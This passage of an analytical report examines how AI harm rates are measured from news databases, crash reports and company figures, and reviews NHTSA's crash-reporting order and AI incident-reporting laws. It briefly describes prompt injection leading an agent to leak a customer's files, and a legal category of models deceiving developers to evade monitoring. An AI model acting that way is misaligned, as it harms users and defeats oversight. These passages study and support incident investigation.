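3. They estimate how much of the count reflects media attention, which they measure by Google searches, and remove it. They skipped this step for driverless cars because they judged that bursts of coverage were too short to matter.

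They then use three standard methods to look for patterns in the corrected series. A hidden Markov model treats each month as belonging to one of several unobserved states and estimates which one. Changepoint detection searches for dates when the average shifted. Cluster analysis groups similar months, regardless of when they occurred.

### Testing the news against mandatory reports

Driverless cars make a good test case because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues could therefore compare the news-based record with a nearly complete one.

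The news-based record had 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025. No month had more than four, and 57 percent of the months had none. The official record had at least one collision in every month of the comparison period, and up to 22 in a month.

The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. News often lags behind events, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the news two months behind, and it was not statistically significant.

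They then applied the phase rules to each series separately. The two gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Someone who relied on the news to judge which phase driverless car collisions were in would have done hardly better than by guessing.

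The two records can diverge, as they did for the driverless taxi company Cruise. In October 2023, one of its taxis struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road, and Cruise suspended its service. Its officially reported collisions then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the average score in the news-based record rose slightly over the next six months, because the accident and its aftermath drew so much coverage.

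This comparison has several flaws, and some of them make the news look less reliable than it may be. In 46 of the 85 months compared, the news-based record had no incidents. Those months got the phase "no evidenced occurrence", which the official record never had, so they could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed about a third of the time, when chance would have produced roughly a fifth. That is better, but still weak. (The dates given for the comparison, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74 months, so either the dates or the number of months must be wrong.)

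The two records also cover different things. The 75 incidents include some outside California, crashes of Teslas under human supervision, a case in which the navigation app Waze sent drivers towards a wildfire, and allegations that Tesla had misdescribed its software. None of these would appear among California's reports of driverless collisions, so part of the mismatch comes from what Abraham and colleagues chose to compare.

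The same problem affects their estimate of the incident rate. They divided 39 incidents, some from outside California, by 23.4 million miles driven in California, which gave 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate appeared to fall, but the drop could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Their conclusion that more driving, rather than greater danger, explained the number of incidents may be right, but these data can't establish it.

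A more basic problem is that there are very few incidents. The average month had about 0.6, so a month with just one has a score of about 0.4. Abraham and colleagues give 0.3 as the cutoff for a high score, which can make that month "endemic, unmitigated". With a cutoff of 0.5, the same month becomes "endemic, mitigated". The label for a whole industry can therefore depend on one news story and an arbitrary cutoff. The choice between the two cutoffs moves 26 months from one phase to the other. Although the stated cutoff is 0.3, the published results match 0.5.

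More elaborate statistics don't help much with so few incidents. The hidden Markov model failed on this data, and Abraham and colleagues kept its six states only to match their six phases. The changepoints hardly matched the clusters.

### Can experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone can't identify the phase, and that a panel of experts should decide, using the statistics as one input. They worked through the driverless car data themselves, without convening a panel, to show how experts might reason.

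They removed the Tesla incidents and a few small trials elsewhere, which left only California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on how much the cars drive. On that assumption, they identified three turning points in the news reports: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022, and Cruise's exit after the accident in October 2023. The period of greatest risk in the official data falls roughly between the last two.

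This shows that people who know an industry can get more from news reports than a formula can. An expert would know, for example, that Cruise's suspension took its cars off the road, whatever the volume of coverage suggested. But Abraham and colleagues also had the official record, so the test was not blind. They also assumed that cars don't become more dangerous, when harm data should be used to find out whether they do. They acknowledge that their reasoning detects changes in the number of cars on the road, not in the risk per car. A fair test would give several experts only the news reports, ask each for a phase, and compare their answers with the official data.

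### Comparing two periods

Mengesha and colleagues attempt the simpler task of determining only whether exposure and the harm rate went up or down between two periods. If the chance of an incident being recorded is the same in both periods, it cancels out when we divide one count by the other, so we don't need to know it. But that chance may well change, as it did in the invented chatbot example.

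Their method starts with a precise question about a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" Vague questions such as "Are chatbots becoming more dangerous?" don't specify what to count or what to divide the count by.

The analyst then estimates the amount of harm and the exposure in each period, using the best evidence available. There are four tiers:

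1. Measure directly, from an authoritative source such as mandatory crash reports.
2. Combine partial sources and indirect measures.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

We can only be as confident in the answer as we are in its weakest estimate. Incident databases usually give only a minimum for the total harm, which can't be less than the harm already recorded.

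The two trends together give one of four trajectories.

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

An escalating harm calls for an urgent response, while a concentrating one calls for protecting the smaller group still exposed. If the evidence can't establish both trends, the harm can't be classified, as was the case for AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake investment scams. The trajectory doesn't show how much harm there is. A "mitigating" harm can still be growing if use grows faster than the rate falls.

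### Chatbots and self-harm

In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues consider people in the United States who talk to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, and compare 2024 with 2025.

The databases were little help. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. It estimated that those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Almost all of these cases came from two entries that were not about single events, one of which concerned OpenAI's own statement about how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from eight to 77, but removing duplicates and general stories left only one incident for 2024 and three for 2025.

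So they built an estimate from other sources, in three steps:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18 percent were in the United States. Its share of web traffic to the main AI services fell from about 75 to 60 percent. Scaling up gives 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start, and 243 million at the end.
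2. **Exposure.** They assumed that 0.15 percent of these users had a relevant conversation in any given week. That gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Harm.** They assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60 percent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. That gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

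Harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the harm rate fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.55, of its former level. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7.) Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory as mitigating. They give that classification a weight of 59 percent, unclassifiable 32 percent and escalating 10 percent.

### How much rests on one company's figures

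OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figure considerably.

The 0.15 percent figure hardly affects the harm rate, though. Doubling it would double both the harmful conversations and all the relevant conversations, so the rate would stay the same. The number of users affects the rate only by changing how much weight each month gets. The estimated harm rate is the average share of bad responses, which was 60 percent in 2024 and about 33 percent in 2025, so almost the whole result depends on the assumed fall from 60 to 20 to 8 percent.

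Mengesha and colleagues derived those percentages from OpenAI's published results, using simplifying assumptions that they don't spell out. OpenAI reported three relevant results for self-harm and suicide:

- On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the October 2025 version of its GPT-5 model responded as intended 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version.
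- Clinicians who graded responses to difficult conversations found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older one.
- In real use, OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65 percent less common.

None of these is the share of real conversations that go badly. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The 60 percent is therefore probably much too high, and so are the totals of 2.4 and 4 million. If the assumed percentages are all too high by the same factor, the error cancels out and the estimated fall is still right, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they are.

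The size of the fall also depends on which of OpenAI's results we use. Going from 60 to 8 percent is a cut of 87 percent, but the clinicians found a cut of only 52 percent between GPT-4o and the new model, which would take 60 percent down to about 29 percent. Using 29 percent, the harm rate in 2025 would be roughly 0.7 to 0.8 times its 2024 level, depending on what we assume for August and September.

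OpenAI's count of undesired responses may also include answers that are clumsy but harmless, because it covers any response that doesn't fully meet the company's standards. Even the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time about which responses were desirable. The method counts all undesired responses equally, although one that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts matters more than many that only omit a helpline number.

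The other large assumption is that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT. By the end of 2025, other chatbots accounted for about 40 percent of use, and Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, the next largest. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI may differ most, because their designers make them agreeable and engaging, and they are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. If every other chatbot had stayed at 60 percent while ChatGPT improved as assumed, the overall rate in 2025 would have been about 44 percent, or 0.73 of its former level.

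We can therefore be more confident that the rate fell than about how much it fell. Even if the smaller improvement the clinicians found is correct and no other chatbot improved, the rate would have fallen by more than 10 percent. But if OpenAI's improvement on difficult tests did not carry over to ordinary conversations, or if other chatbots got worse, the rate may not have fallen.

The 59 percent weight doesn't reflect these doubts well. It comes from a program that draws random values for harm and exposure as if their errors were unrelated, although one estimate is a multiple of the other. It also relies on the analysts' rough guess that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. More news reports would not improve the estimate much, because even the highest count from the AI Incident Database, 110,025, is less than 3 percent of the 4 million harmful conversations estimated for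 2025. For harms this private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies.

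## Who holds the data on AI harm, and who can make them share it?

Companies hold most of the information that news reports leave out. A chatbot company has records of conversations, a carmaker may have recordings from its cars' sensors, and both know roughly how much people use their products. Outsiders can use this information only if the company chooses to publish it, as OpenAI did with its self-harm figures, or a government requires it to.

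NHTSA's Standing General Order is a detailed example of how a government can make companies share data on harm. Since 2021, it has required companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars and driver assistance systems.

### Which crashes companies must report

The federal Safety Act lets NHTSA require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". The agency used that power to issue the order, whose current version is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Only the companies named in the order have to report. There were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), including carmakers, software developers, parts suppliers and operators of driverless fleets.

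The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must pay attention throughout. Companies must report a wider range of crashes for automated driving systems, because there may be no human to correct a mistake.

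| What happened in the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody died or went to hospital for treatment | Report | Report | 5 days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user | Report | Report | 5 days |
| An air bag went off in any vehicle | Report | Report | 5 days |
| A truck towed away any vehicle | Report | No report | 5 days |
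| Property damage probably above $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |

The deadline runs from the day the company learns of the crash. A news story or a customer's complaint is enough to start it, even if the company hasn't checked whether the allegation is true. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations.

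A crash counts only if the system was on, or someone tried to switch it on, at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice that answers public comments on the order, that control may pass between the car and the driver shortly before a crash, and that the driver may be confused about which of them is driving. If companies reported only crashes in which the system was on at impact, they could leave out any crash in which it handed over control too late for the driver to react.

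The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, wants to shorten the window from 30 seconds to five, as in a United Nations regulation that European countries use. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds and about 480 feet in five. The longer window seems better for finding defects. It certainly includes some crashes that the system had nothing to do with, but investigators can discard those reports, and they can't investigate a crash that nobody reported.

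### What changed in June 2025

Under the previous version of the order, companies had one day to report a crash that involved a death, a hospital visit or a vulnerable road user, and had to send an update within ten days. They now have five days to report, and need to send updates only when they learn something new. NHTSA had found that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff on call over weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash.

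The amendment also reduced the number of crashes that companies have to report. Carmakers no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* singled out this change for criticism. Companies with automated cars used to have to report every crash, but they can now leave out minor ones in which another vehicle hit their car and the damage was probably $1,000 or less. When several companies would otherwise have to report the same crash, usually only one now has to.

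These changes make it harder to compare crash counts from before and after June 2025. Companies could leave out some minor crashes for the second half of 2025, so the new rules may explain part of the fall in driverless cars' crash rate that Mengesha and colleagues estimated.

The amended order runs from 24 April 2025 to April 2028. NHTSA also needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget to collect the information. The last approval was given in March 2023 for three years. In May 2026, NHTSA asked for another three years.

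A permanent rule would be harder for a later administration to drop. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported that NHTSA had announced a proposal while the old version was still in force. In May 2026 the agency still described the rule as planned and had not yet published a proposal.

### Too many reports or too few?

Carmakers and consumer advocates both criticise the order, for nearly opposite reasons. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports. About half of new cars in model year 2025 offered a Level 2 system that combines steering assistance with adaptive cruise control, so the order will soon apply to most new cars Americans buy. The Alliance argues that NHTSA should set up a scheme of that size through the normal regulatory process, with public consultation, rather than by issuing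 an order.

It also says NHTSA underestimates the work. The agency expects companies to spend two hours on each report, or 19,208 hours a year, at a cost of about $2.4 million. But carmakers have to check every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. Between 2018 and 2022, they sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year under a separate reporting scheme.

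The Alliance is probably right that screening takes more time than reporting. But if companies spent two hours on each of 18,000 claims, at NHTSA's average labour cost of $126 an hour, screening would cost them about $4.5 million a year, or 30 cents for each new car sold in the United States. Even several times that amount would be small for an industry of this size.

Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, supports the order but thinks it lets companies avoid learning about crashes. Companies have to report only the crashes they have notice of, and don't have to look for others. Ford, for example, took weeks to learn of deaths in two crashes involving its BlueCruise system. It collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to send crash data. It learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after the crash,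 and of deaths in Philadelphia a month after the crash there, when federal investigators called.

Consumer Reports wants companies that are technically able to monitor their cars to be required to identify crashes. Otherwise, a company that monitors its cars closely will report more crashes than one that doesn't, even if their cars are equally safe. NHTSA warns readers about this on *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where it publishes the data. Automated cars generally belong to fleets and have many sensors, so their operators learn of crashes quickly and in detail. But most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

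NHTSA left the order unchanged. It said that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations, and that many of the proposed changes would burden companies more or require an expensive overhaul of the system.

### What the public can't see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, after removing personal information. Companies can ask it to keep three other fields confidential:

- the version of the automated driving or driver assistance system
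- whether the car was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the company intends the system to work
- the narrative, a written description of what happened

The agency still sees all three. Once a company has properly filed a confidentiality claim, the agency withholds them from the public unless its chief counsel decides otherwise.

Tesla makes this claim for almost every report. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), an investigation for the electric vehicle news site Electrek, found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports for every year since 2019. The order dates from 2021 but also covers older crashes that a company learns about later. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of their narratives.

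Tesla formally claims that all three fields are confidential business information. It has a plausible commercial reason to keep the software version secret, since rivals could use it to work out how quickly the software was improving. That seems a weaker reason to redact an entire account of a crash on a public road. NHTSA asks companies to bracket only the specific words they want to protect, and Consumer Reports argues that details of such crashes should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

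Some facts remain visible, including the city, month, road type, time of day and the car's speed before the crash. Lambert used them to match reports with crashes in the local news. In *Tesla's record month* (2026), he identified four fatal crashes from July 2026 in which Tesla itself had reported that Autopilot or "Full Self-Driving", its more advanced Level 2 system, was engaged. The four crashes killed seven people. In one, a Tesla carrying a paying passenger turned left in front of a motorcycle in Maryland, killing the passenger and both people on the motorcycle. Nobody had told the public that a driver assistance system was involved in any of the four crashes.

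An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash. It may have been switched on up to 30 seconds earlier, or the driver may have overridden it. Readers would look to the narrative to find out, so the redactions make it difficult to tell whether the system was at fault.

Tesla files about 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 crashes so far. As Lambert acknowledges, its customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than anyone else's, so this share doesn't show that its systems are more dangerous. Tesla can also detect crashes remotely, which some other manufacturers can't. Its monthly count rose from 135 in March 2026 to 236 in July, the highest yet. The reporting rules didn't change between those months, so they can't explain the rise, but people may have used the systems more.

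### Why a missing number matters

To find out whether a software update made a system safer, we need the harm rate for each version:

harm rate of a version = crashes with that version ÷ miles driven with that version

In this invented example, a company's customers use two versions during the same month.

| | Old version | New version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Miles driven | 300 million | 100 million | 400 million |
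| Crashes per million miles | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The new version is three times as dangerous as the old one. Someone who knows the mileage but not which version each crashed car was running can calculate only the overall rate of 0.3. If the mileage is missing instead, they see 60 crashes for each version and may conclude that the update made no difference. For most companies, the public knows the version but not the mileage, because NHTSA doesn't require anyone to report mileage or the number of cars on the road. For Tesla, the public order data include neither the version nor the mileage, so the public sees only the total of 120 crashes.

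The problem gets worse as customers install the update. If in the following month they drove 100 million miles with the old version and 300 million with the new one, and neither version's crash rate changed, there would be 200 crashes. An outsider would see crashes rise by two thirds and couldn't tell whether the cause was more driving, a change in the weather or a bad update.

NHTSA defends the lack of mileage data by saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The order works reasonably well for that purpose, since three similar crashes can suggest a defect without mileage data, and the agency can demand mileage once it opens an investigation. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues against the order on the grounds that data without mileage don't allow valid comparisons. Adding one mileage figure per version per month would remove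 much of that objection, and companies that can update their cars over the air should already have a good idea of the number.

Waymo's crash rates are available only because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and even they don't separate one software version from another.

### California's mileage reports

California collects the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Companies testing driverless cars there send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) annual reports that break down the miles by vehicle and month. The reports also list disengagements, occasions on which the test driver or the system ended automated driving. No equivalent exists for the whole country, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the national mileage.

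The Californian data have gaps too. They don't cover Level 2 systems, so they give no mileage for Tesla's driver assistance. The DMV designed the annual reports for test driving, while companies reported the miles they drove with paying passengers to a different agency, the California Public Utilities Commission. The mileage totals also don't show which software version a car was running, so researchers can calculate a rate for a company but not for an update.

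### What Cruise left out

A duty to report is also of limited use if the company leaves out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. The company's first report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order and its update ten days after the crash both described the collision but not the dragging. Cruise also met officials from several agencies on 3 October. The DMV said the video it saw at its meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned from another agency that the car had then moved again. Cruise said it had shown the whole video.

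Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself". They played it over a poor internet connection and didn't mention the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators more than a plan to deceive them.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding its taxi business that December.

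The omission mattered because the dragging pointed to a specific defect in how the software decided what to do after a collision. A human driver might also have hit a woman thrown suddenly in front of the car, but almost any human driver would have known that she was underneath it. Cruise later recalled its whole fleet to correct the defect.

The multiple-choice parts of a crash report would have shown a car, a pedestrian and a serious injury, whether or not the car moved again and dragged the pedestrian. The dragging belonged in the narrative, one of the three fields that a company can ask NHTSA to hide. Regulators discovered what had happened because a recording existed and they could compare what Cruise had told different agencies.

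### Reporting laws for other kinds of AI

Lawmakers have recently created reporting duties for AI systems other than cars. The European Union's AI Act has one for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, and another for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. In the United States, California created reporting duties in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York did so with the RAISE Act.

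| Law | Who reports | What | To whom, and how fast | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the system | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law | National authorities; 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | No routine publication of reports |
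| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Companies that provide the model | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; "without undue delay" | No routine publication of reports |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
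| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; 72 hours | An annual report by that office |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's reporting duty for models with systemic risk has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines, which range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

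The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In practice, the duty to report incidents should begin on the same dates, because companies can hardly report under the high-risk rules before those rules define which systems are high-risk.

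So the public still has very little to read. California's first summary isn't due until 2027, and it will combine incidents so that readers can't identify the companies. State law also exempts the individual reports from public records requests.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
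2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law uses this term for certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

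The fourth is a near miss, because nobody needs to have been hurt. Including it makes sense for very rare disasters, because people would learn too late if they waited for harm. But the list leaves out most of the harm that AI causes now. A patient who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice doesn't fit any of the four, and neither does a teenager whose suicidal thoughts a chatbot encouraged. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes a single death, but only if someone establishes that the AI system led to it directly or indirectly.

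None of these laws requires companies to report exposure, such as the number of conversations or users, so even full compliance would produce a list of serious events rather than a harm rate, much as the Standing General Order does. The lists could still help identify new kinds of failure, as NHTSA's crash reports have.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim examined how other industries handle this in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). They reviewed nine case studies from safety-critical industries, and identified seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make:

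- the policy goal
- who submits reports and who receives them
- which types of incident to include
- whether to include events that could have caused harm but didn't
- whether and how to enforce reporting
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what happens after a report arrives

How to collect reports depends on who is collecting them and why. A regulator that wants to punish violations needs to know who was responsible and have the power to demand an answer. An organisation that wants to learn about mistakes may do better by promising confidentiality, especially if it isn't a regulator. American aviation uses both approaches. Operators have to report accidents to federal investigators, while pilots can describe their own errors in confidence to a programme run by NASA, which can't fine them or take away their licences.

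Compulsory reporting is much better for estimating harm rates, because the share of events that companies report can vary enormously when reporting is voluntary. The AI Incident Database has had little success asking for voluntary reports.

Mandatory reporting works less well for events that only the company can see. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice and the user ignores it, no police officer or journalist will find out. An employee may be the only person who noticed, and is unlikely to volunteer the information if it could lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Cruise had the same incentive to withhold information, even in a compulsory report, because it had good reason to fear losing its permits. Making the reports confidential might have encouraged more candour, but it would also have made it harder for anyone outside the government to notice what was missing.

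It seems sensible to have both a legal duty to report severe harms that outsiders can at least partly verify and a confidential channel for near misses and internal mistakes. For automated driving, NHTSA has only the legal duty. When commenters asked it to add near misses to the Standing General Order, it declined because of the extra burden.

### What an investigator needs

After an AI system is reported to have caused harm, someone still has to find out why. Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan consider this problem in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Agents are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or buying things, usually through other software.

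They divide the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request.

Suppose an agent sends a customer's private files to a stranger. The developer may have trained it badly, an attacker may have tricked it, or it may have confused two people with the same name. Each cause calls for a different countermeasure, and a news story about the leak would probably be the same for all three. Ezell and colleagues list the information that would help to tell them apart:

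- **Activity logs.** These include the user's prompts, the developer's standing instructions, the agent's written reasoning, the web pages and files it read, and the actions it took.
- **System documentation and access.** Investigators need to know which model and version was running and how the developer had trained and configured it. They may also need to use the system themselves to try to reproduce the failure.
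- **Information about tools.** This covers the other software that the agent could use, what that software allowed it to do, and any errors it produced.

In the example, the web pages would show whether somebody had planted instructions, and the written reasoning might show that the agent had mixed up the two names. (The reasoning is useful evidence but not proof, because what a model writes doesn't always reflect what determined its action.)

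Much of this is more sensitive than a description of a car crash. Logs may contain medical details, passwords or the private messages of people who never used the agent. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what every incident report should include from what companies should keep and give to investigators on request. But if a company deletes its logs after 30 days, investigators can't use them to explain a harm that comes to light in a lawsuit a year later. If the company has also retired the model, nobody can rerun the old version to see whether it would repeat the mistake.

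## How long does a measured harm rate stay valid when the AI system keeps changing?

Once a company retires a model, the model's past failures become harder to explain and its harm rate becomes less useful. A harm rate describes a system during the period when harms were counted, but people need it for decisions about the current system, which may work differently, have different users or be able to do more. Staleness is the resulting loss of predictive value.

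Outdated data was a minor problem for seat belt estimates, but AI developers replace their main models within months. How useful the old data remains depends on what has changed, how fast, and whether there is good reason to think the new version is no worse.

### Three ways for a rate to go stale

An overall harm rate is an average over everything people do with a system. If a share *p*₁ of conversations belongs to one type, with harm rate *r*₁, a share *p*₂ to another, and so on, the overall rate is

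λ = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + …

A new model, or an update to an old one, changes the rates *r*, possibly raising them for some uses and lowering them for others. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 with a bug that made it worse at understanding images. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a fix three days later, with advice that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. The model's name stayed the same. Other changes probably don't affect the rates, as when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster without altering the model itself.

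New users or new uses change the shares *p*, even if the model stays the same. Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's conversations are about health, and these cause harm in 10 of every million, while the others cause harm in one of every million. The overall rate is 1.45 per million. If health grows to 10 percent of conversations, the overall rate rises by 31 percent, to 1.9, although no type of conversation has become more dangerous. Real shifts can be this large. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey from December 2025 in which 32 percent of US adults had used chatbots for health information, twice as many as in 2024. In the example, separate rates for health and for everything else would have stayed valid. Breaking a rate down by use can therefore keep it valid for longer, but it leaves fewer events in each category.

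New tools or permissions add terms to the sum. In September 2026 OpenAI opened a public trial of a service for building agents. On 29 September it let those agents work in a web browser, and on 23 October it let them schedule their own follow-up tasks. A week later, customers could have a model decide whether to approve an agent's requests to use tools. A business could switch on all three without changing the underlying model. An agent that misunderstands a travel question might buy a ticket, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Records from before the change contain no such purchases because the system couldn't make them. The conversation is also a poor unit of exposure for an agent that works through a list of tasks every night.

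(Attackers can make a rate stale as well, by changing their methods while the company and its customers change nothing.)

### How fast models come and go

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, GPT-5.5 on 24 April and GPT-5.6 on 9 July, according to its *Changelog*. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a volunteer-maintained list of software versions. OpenAI replaced its most capable general model about every nine weeks and released cheaper and specialised models in between. At that pace, it would release nearly three new top models during the 170-day average reporting delay that Abraham and colleagues found for driverless car incidents.

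Some changes are easy to miss because the model's name stays the same. OpenAI's "chat-latest" gives developers whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI put a new model behind that name on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's Gemini models, has similar names that switch automatically to the newest stable version. An incident report that uses such a name also needs the date to identify the model.

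Old models disappear more slowly. The table shows how long developers could use, or will be able to use, each of six models. The dates come from Google Cloud, from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which lists retirement dates for its Claude models.

| Model | Released | Retirement | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 months |
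| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 16 months |

AI developers release models much faster than they retire them, so many versions are in use at once. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active models. A harm rate for "Claude" would be an average over all of them, and the mix would change every month as customers switched models.

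A model can also be retired in one place and stay available in another. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, ChatGPT users lost access to GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, less than four months after its release, while developers kept it. After that, most people using GPT-5.1 were customers of other companies' products. A harm rate measured among ChatGPT users in January would have been a poor guide to the rate among the remaining users, even though the model was the same.

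### How far back should the data go?

Counting over a longer period reduces chance error by including more events, but it also brings in older data. If the rate changes steadily, we can calculate the period that best balances these two effects. Suppose the harm rate is now λ and has been changing by *d* a month, and people use the system *e* times a month. An analyst estimates λ by dividing the number of harmful events in the last *W* months by the number of uses in those months.

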